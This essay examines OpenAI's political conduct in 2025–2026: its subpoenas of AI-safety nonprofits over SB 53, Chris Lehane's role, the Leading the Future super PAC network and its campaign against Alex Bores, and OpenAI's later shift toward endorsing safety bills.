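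Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered by publishing the list of nine requests, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #15*. Several concern Musk and his associates. Others cover the names of all Encode's funders and every document about changes to OpenAI's structure. The seventh is for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". This includes anything about coordination with Musk but is not limited to messages about him.

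### Kwon's defense

Kwon said it was reasonable to wonder why a safety group would side with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was funding or coordinating with Encode. He called subpoenas "a routine step in litigation" and said the deputy was working for a standard delivery service and had called Calvin ahead of time. He defended the request about SB 53 by saying that lawyers usually first ask for "all" documents and then negotiate what the other side will produce. He added that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on harmonizing it with other standards.

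Mowshowitz replied to Kwon's last claim, "You opposed SB 53." The claim is defensible in a narrow sense, because the committee's September summary names five business groups that opposed the bill or wanted it amended, and OpenAI is not among them. But Lehane had asked the governor to let companies like OpenAI satisfy the state's requirements by other means, which a company can do without formally opposing a bill.

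Kwon's argument about legal drafting deserves more weight. OpenAI did not get the documents. Encode objected, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said only that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that the time for gathering evidence was over. This is consistent with lawyers asking for too much and then moving on, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill to defend itself against Musk.

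Michael Page, a former litigator, made the most detailed case against Kwon. Page had worked at OpenAI and had campaigned against the restructuring with several of the subpoenaed groups, so he was not neutral. He acknowledged that OpenAI had accused Musk of harassment in its counterclaims, which gave it a right to relevant evidence from others if its requests were narrow and well founded. But he said it was highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing an amicus brief, and that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Three other subpoenaed groups, including the Midas Project, had not filed a brief, but all three had criticized the restructuring. Kwon replied that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's position, and that its subpoena did not mention SB 53. In that subpoena, OpenAI did request the identities of all the group's funders and all its documents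 about OpenAI's governance.

Mowshowitz likewise wrote that sending subpoenas at all was "totally a routine step", but that requests this broad, over an amicus brief, were "quite the opposite". He did not fault OpenAI for asking whether Musk had given Encode money. He objected mainly to the seventh request, which he called "truly insane". Neel Nanda, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, noted that some of the messages involved former OpenAI employees. Complying could have exposed people who had spoken in private with supporters of a whistleblower bill.

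The motive for the requests is not as well documented as their scope. Calvin believed that OpenAI wanted to intimidate its critics. Page thought the requests were either intimidation or a fishing expedition, and that either way the legal costs amounted to a tax on criticism. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Mowshowitz said he would not have made it "that big a deal" if Kwon had admitted this and apologized, but Kwon had defended the requests as normal.

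Mowshowitz was also unsure what OpenAI's leaders believed. In September he thought they were probably lying when they claimed that a conspiracy was behind their critics, but he allowed that the pressure of fighting Musk might have made them paranoid. If they did suspect Encode of working for Musk, the subpoenas could have been abusive but not in bad faith.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was among the critics. He wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam recalled an earlier dispute in which a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had challenged agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing OpenAI. The company had admitted that mistake and corrected it. Mowshowitz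 praised Achiam and used the same episode to argue that Kwon's response was worse.

### Lehane's role and the call to fire him

Nothing made public directly links Lehane to the decision to send the subpoenas. His LinkedIn post defended OpenAI's work on the bill, but he doesn't appear to have given his own account of the subpoenas. The main public defense of them came from Kwon. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, also defended them as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI hired O'Leary, once Newsom's chief of staff, as its vice president of global policy, according to her former law firm, Jenner & Block.

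The case against Lehane is circumstantial. He ran OpenAI's policy work, wrote to Newsom about state AI rules in the month the subpoenas went out, and had a reputation for punishing critics. Mowshowitz also called Lehane the inventor of the phrase "vast right wing conspiracy" and said he had used it to dismiss Monica Lewinsky's true allegations about President Clinton. Mowshowitz therefore saw accusing OpenAI's critics of a conspiracy as "classic behavior".

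A reader who checked this history posted a correction. Lehane's memo dates from July 1995, before Clinton's relationship with Lewinsky began that November, and it doesn't contain the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy", which Hillary Clinton made famous in a 1998 interview. The memo's references to conspiracies are mostly to conspiracy theories that the right was spreading about the Clintons. The reader did think some criticism of the memo was fair, because it also treated a few accurate stories as products of the same rumor-spreading. But the precedent Mowshowitz described did not happen, so his case for blaming Lehane for the subpoenas rests on Lehane's job and reputation.

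Mowshowitz nevertheless concluded that OpenAI's problems "include Chris Lehane", however far they extended beyond him. He wrote that if the company wanted to show it meant to do better, "it can fire Chris Lehane", which would substantially improve his opinion of OpenAI. A prompt apology from Altman would have been easier, and would have made Mowshowitz about 50% less concerned about the incident, even if Lehane stayed.

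The letter is a better reason for this demand than the subpoenas, since Lehane signed it. OpenAI kept him anyway.

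## Leading the Future and OpenAI's responsibility for it

In August 2025, the month of Lehane's letter to Newsom and the first subpoenas, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network that backs politicians friendly to the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of its main donors, and Lehane had helped set it up. In *OpenAI #16*, while summarizing the commentator Anton Leicht's argument, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was spending money "by nominal proxy" to defeat anyone who tried to regulate it "in any way". His wording implies both that the network opposes all AI regulation and that it is in effect OpenAI's project.

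### How the network works

Leading the Future spends in Republican primaries through one committee, American Mission, and in Democratic primaries through another, Think Big. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs advocacy campaigns and does not have to disclose its donors. One of the network's two leaders, Zac Moffatt, was digital director for the Republican Mitt Romney, and the other, Josh Vlasto, worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo.

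The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Smaller backers include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

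*OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Leading the Future's founders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Lehane had helped create. Vlasto was Fairshake's spokesman. Fairshake spent heavily against a few candidates to warn others. Besides its campaign against Katie Porter, it spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in 2024, according to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). All three lost, and Piper thinks the spending probably made many other candidates reluctant to propose rules for crypto.

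A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. In June 2026 the group admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous accounts on X. One of them, "John Doomer", posed as an AI critic and posted violent messages, including a picture of an assault rifle, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. Impersonating an opponent to discredit him is bad faith. It is less clear who approved the account, since Build American AI blamed the vendor.

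### Whether the network opposes all regulation

When Leading the Future launched, its leaders complained of "a patchwork of regulation" and promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the politicians who supported them. They chose to start in Ohio, California, New York and Illinois, the last three of which later passed frontier safety laws. Later in 2025, the network spent $10 million on a campaign urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. Mowshowitz's description fits that first year fairly well, at least with respect to the states.

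But the network says that it supports regulation and that Congress should take the lead, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Vlasto told CNBC that he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework". He denied opposing state laws and pointed out that the network supported New York's RAISE Act. Build American AI has also endorsed Illinois's SB 315.

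Both endorsements came late. Build American AI backed SB 315 after the legislature had passed it. The network backed the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul had weakened its reporting rules and penalties, and it still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored it. CNBC attributes that campaign largely to his push for a stronger version. Endorsing a law that has already passed requires giving up almost nothing, so the $8 million is better evidence of what the network wanted.

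Leading the Future's network also spent $259,000 to support Representative Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act but had also co-written the earlier draft with broad preemption. The network has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI rules or a halt to new data centers, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

Mowshowitz is therefore wrong that the network opposes all regulation. It opposes politicians who want stricter rules than the industry has accepted, and it would rather leave regulation to a deadlocked Congress than to the states.

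### Whether it is OpenAI's project

OpenAI answered this charge on June 1, 2026, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The company said that it had never given money to a super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the network nor could see into its operations. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," it wrote.

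OpenAI's statement did not mention Lehane. He, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs had joined early talks on promoting industry-friendly policies, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Obsolete quotes. Lehane then advised on creating the super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy also believe that he picked Vlasto to help lead the network, and neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Lehane told Wired that he was no longer involved and had given the network no feedback since its launch. OpenAI's statement was still misleading because it left out his role, even if every sentence in it was true.

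In May 2026, Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, texted a Transformer reporter that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say", through Moffatt and Vlasto. OpenAI and the network both deny that the company ever contributed. Leading the Future funds Leamer's group, so he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman's donation. That would clear the company of secretly giving money, but it would mean someone inside the network did not see the donation as merely personal. Brockman told Wired that his political giving served OpenAI's mission.

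Current and former OpenAI employees disagree about the connection. One, who posts as Roon, called it a mistake to equate the network with Lehane's department because the two have "entirely opposite views on certain issues". Joshua Achiam, who has since left, said he knew of no relationship between OpenAI, as a company, and Bores, though he did not expect critics to find the distinction meaningful. Michael Page, the former employee who had criticized the subpoenas, said that, as he understood it, the network would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and Lehane could shut it down. He asked to be corrected if he was wrong. Obsolete treats the lack of a correction as significant, though silence on social media is weak evidence.

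Congress may not care about the distinction between OpenAI and Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Theodore Schleifer, who covers political money for the New York Times, explained that a company might accept this confusion because it can disown an executive's personal donation or take credit for it, depending on which is useful at the time.

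The role of other donors weakens the case for calling the network OpenAI's project. Andreessen and Horowitz gave twice as much as the Brockmans, and the network has often taken their firm's positions. When OpenAI began to support stricter rules in 2026, the network softened its messages about state laws but kept funding candidates who opposed such rules. Transformer interprets this as an attempt to please two sponsors who increasingly disagreed. OpenAI's leaders share responsibility for what the network did because they helped create it and pay for it, but the evidence does not show that they ran it.

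### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran in 2026 for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future pledged in November 2025 to stop him and spent about $8 million trying. Public First, a rival network that supports AI regulation and has received $20 million from Anthropic, spent roughly $13 million to help him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Other groups that favor regulation brought the total AI money in the race to $27 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

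Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher's 39%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supports a moratorium on data centers.

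Adam Kovacevich runs the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had warned California about SB 53's burden on startups. He thinks the losing side is making excuses. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. He also told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. On that view, the network's spending worked, because the author of the RAISE Act is not going to Congress.

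Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks made Bores a serious candidate. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is hardly neutral, but some people on the industry's side had doubts too. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy" to argue that the network should have supported Bores, since Lasher might be worse for the industry.

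Neither side can show how the $8 million affected the vote. Bores's supporters outspent the network by more than two to one, and Lasher, who was expected to win, had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

The campaign seems to have failed to frighten other politicians, which was the point of copying Fairshake. A person familiar with the network's strategy said the network was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Within six months, Congress had three major bills before it that would let the government block dangerous models.

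Piper had predicted this the day before the vote. She argued that Fairshake succeeded because few voters were paying attention to crypto, while Americans are coming to care intensely about AI. She may be early, since a Blue Rose Research poll found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had gained more importance than any other.

By early July, 25 of the network's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still awaiting theirs. This is weak evidence of its influence, because AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who usually win anyway. By October 26 the network had spent $27.4 million on primaries, almost a third of it against Bores, and $7.4 million on the general election. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for stricter limits on political money, estimates that AI companies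 and their leaders, including Anthropic, gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms.

### Staff objections and Brockman's withdrawal

The Brockmans had promised $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Leading the Future told the New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it did not.

In May, OpenAI employees confronted Lehane about the network at a meeting that one of them described to Transformer as tense, and pressed the company to clarify the relationship. The June 1 statement followed. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed it for staff that day. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the network. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was glad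 to have something to show congressional staff.

Ten days later Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the network kept reflecting on the company and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The dates in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) show that he decided this before Bores lost, although it looked like an autumn decision because the message became public only on September 30. In July, some of the company's staff together pledged over $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

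The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's decision. His message supports the claim of inside pressure, since he apologized for the distraction to colleagues. But the money was already overdue before the May meeting, so staff pressure may not be the whole explanation. Brockman did not say that the network had been wrong about regulation. In May he had said only that he disagreed with some of its spending.

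### The test Mowshowitz set

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals for a world with AI that outperforms the smartest humans. Most are economic, such as a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital gains and corporate profits, and shorter working hours. Others are safety measures, such as audits, incident reporting and plans for containing dangerous systems after release.

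Mowshowitz called the paper "a PR stunt" in *OpenAI #16*. He liked a few of its ideas, including incident reporting and sharing risk information between countries. But he objected that OpenAI treated superintelligence as an ordinary new technology, like the car or the internet, that would mainly disrupt jobs. He also thought OpenAI did not understand how hard it would be to contain a dangerous system once it was loose.

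He then said that to change his mind, OpenAI would have to spend "political and actual capital" on such changes instead of on things like Leading the Future, and spend enough to risk antagonizing people like David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar. This is a sensible test, because a company can easily publish proposals and then ignore them. Adrien Ecoffet, who led the OpenAI researchers who had suggested many of the ideas, called the skepticism "totally reasonable" and agreed that the company would need to do much more.

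Mowshowitz was equally unimpressed by the promises OpenAI made when it bought TBPN, the technology talk show. The contract gives the show control over its guests, topics and schedule, but Mowshowitz did not believe this would last, because the show would report to Lehane. He called it "already dead". He cited no case of interference, and TBPN had not been especially critical of OpenAI before. Still, a company's chief lobbyist has a clear conflict of interest when he oversees a show that covers the company and its rivals. Bores suggested that TBPN could prove its independence by inviting him on.

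OpenAI did not pass the test at first. That spring it was supporting an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees objected, it withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, which a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed. This put OpenAI in opposition to the firm whose founders were Leading the Future's largest donors, which is close to the kind of antagonism Mowshowitz had asked for. OpenAI lost more goodwill among opponents of regulation that September when it endorsed the FRONTIER Act and several California bills.

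Stanciuc reports that in November OpenAI was preparing a campaign for AI "speed limits". But Lehane also defended the industry's most immediate interest in his memo on the presidential election, warning that support for a data center moratorium could become the 2028 version of the 2002 vote for the Iraq War.

OpenAI has begun to use its political influence as Mowshowitz asked, but the laws it has endorsed cover only part of what it proposed in April. They deal with audits, incident reports and other safety rules, not the wealth fund or the taxes. Brockman stopped giving to Leading the Future, but the $25 million he had already given helped pay for its campaigns. That is the largest known donation by any OpenAI leader in the fight over AI rules, and it went to the side opposing regulation. OpenAI has reported no comparable spending in favor of regulation.
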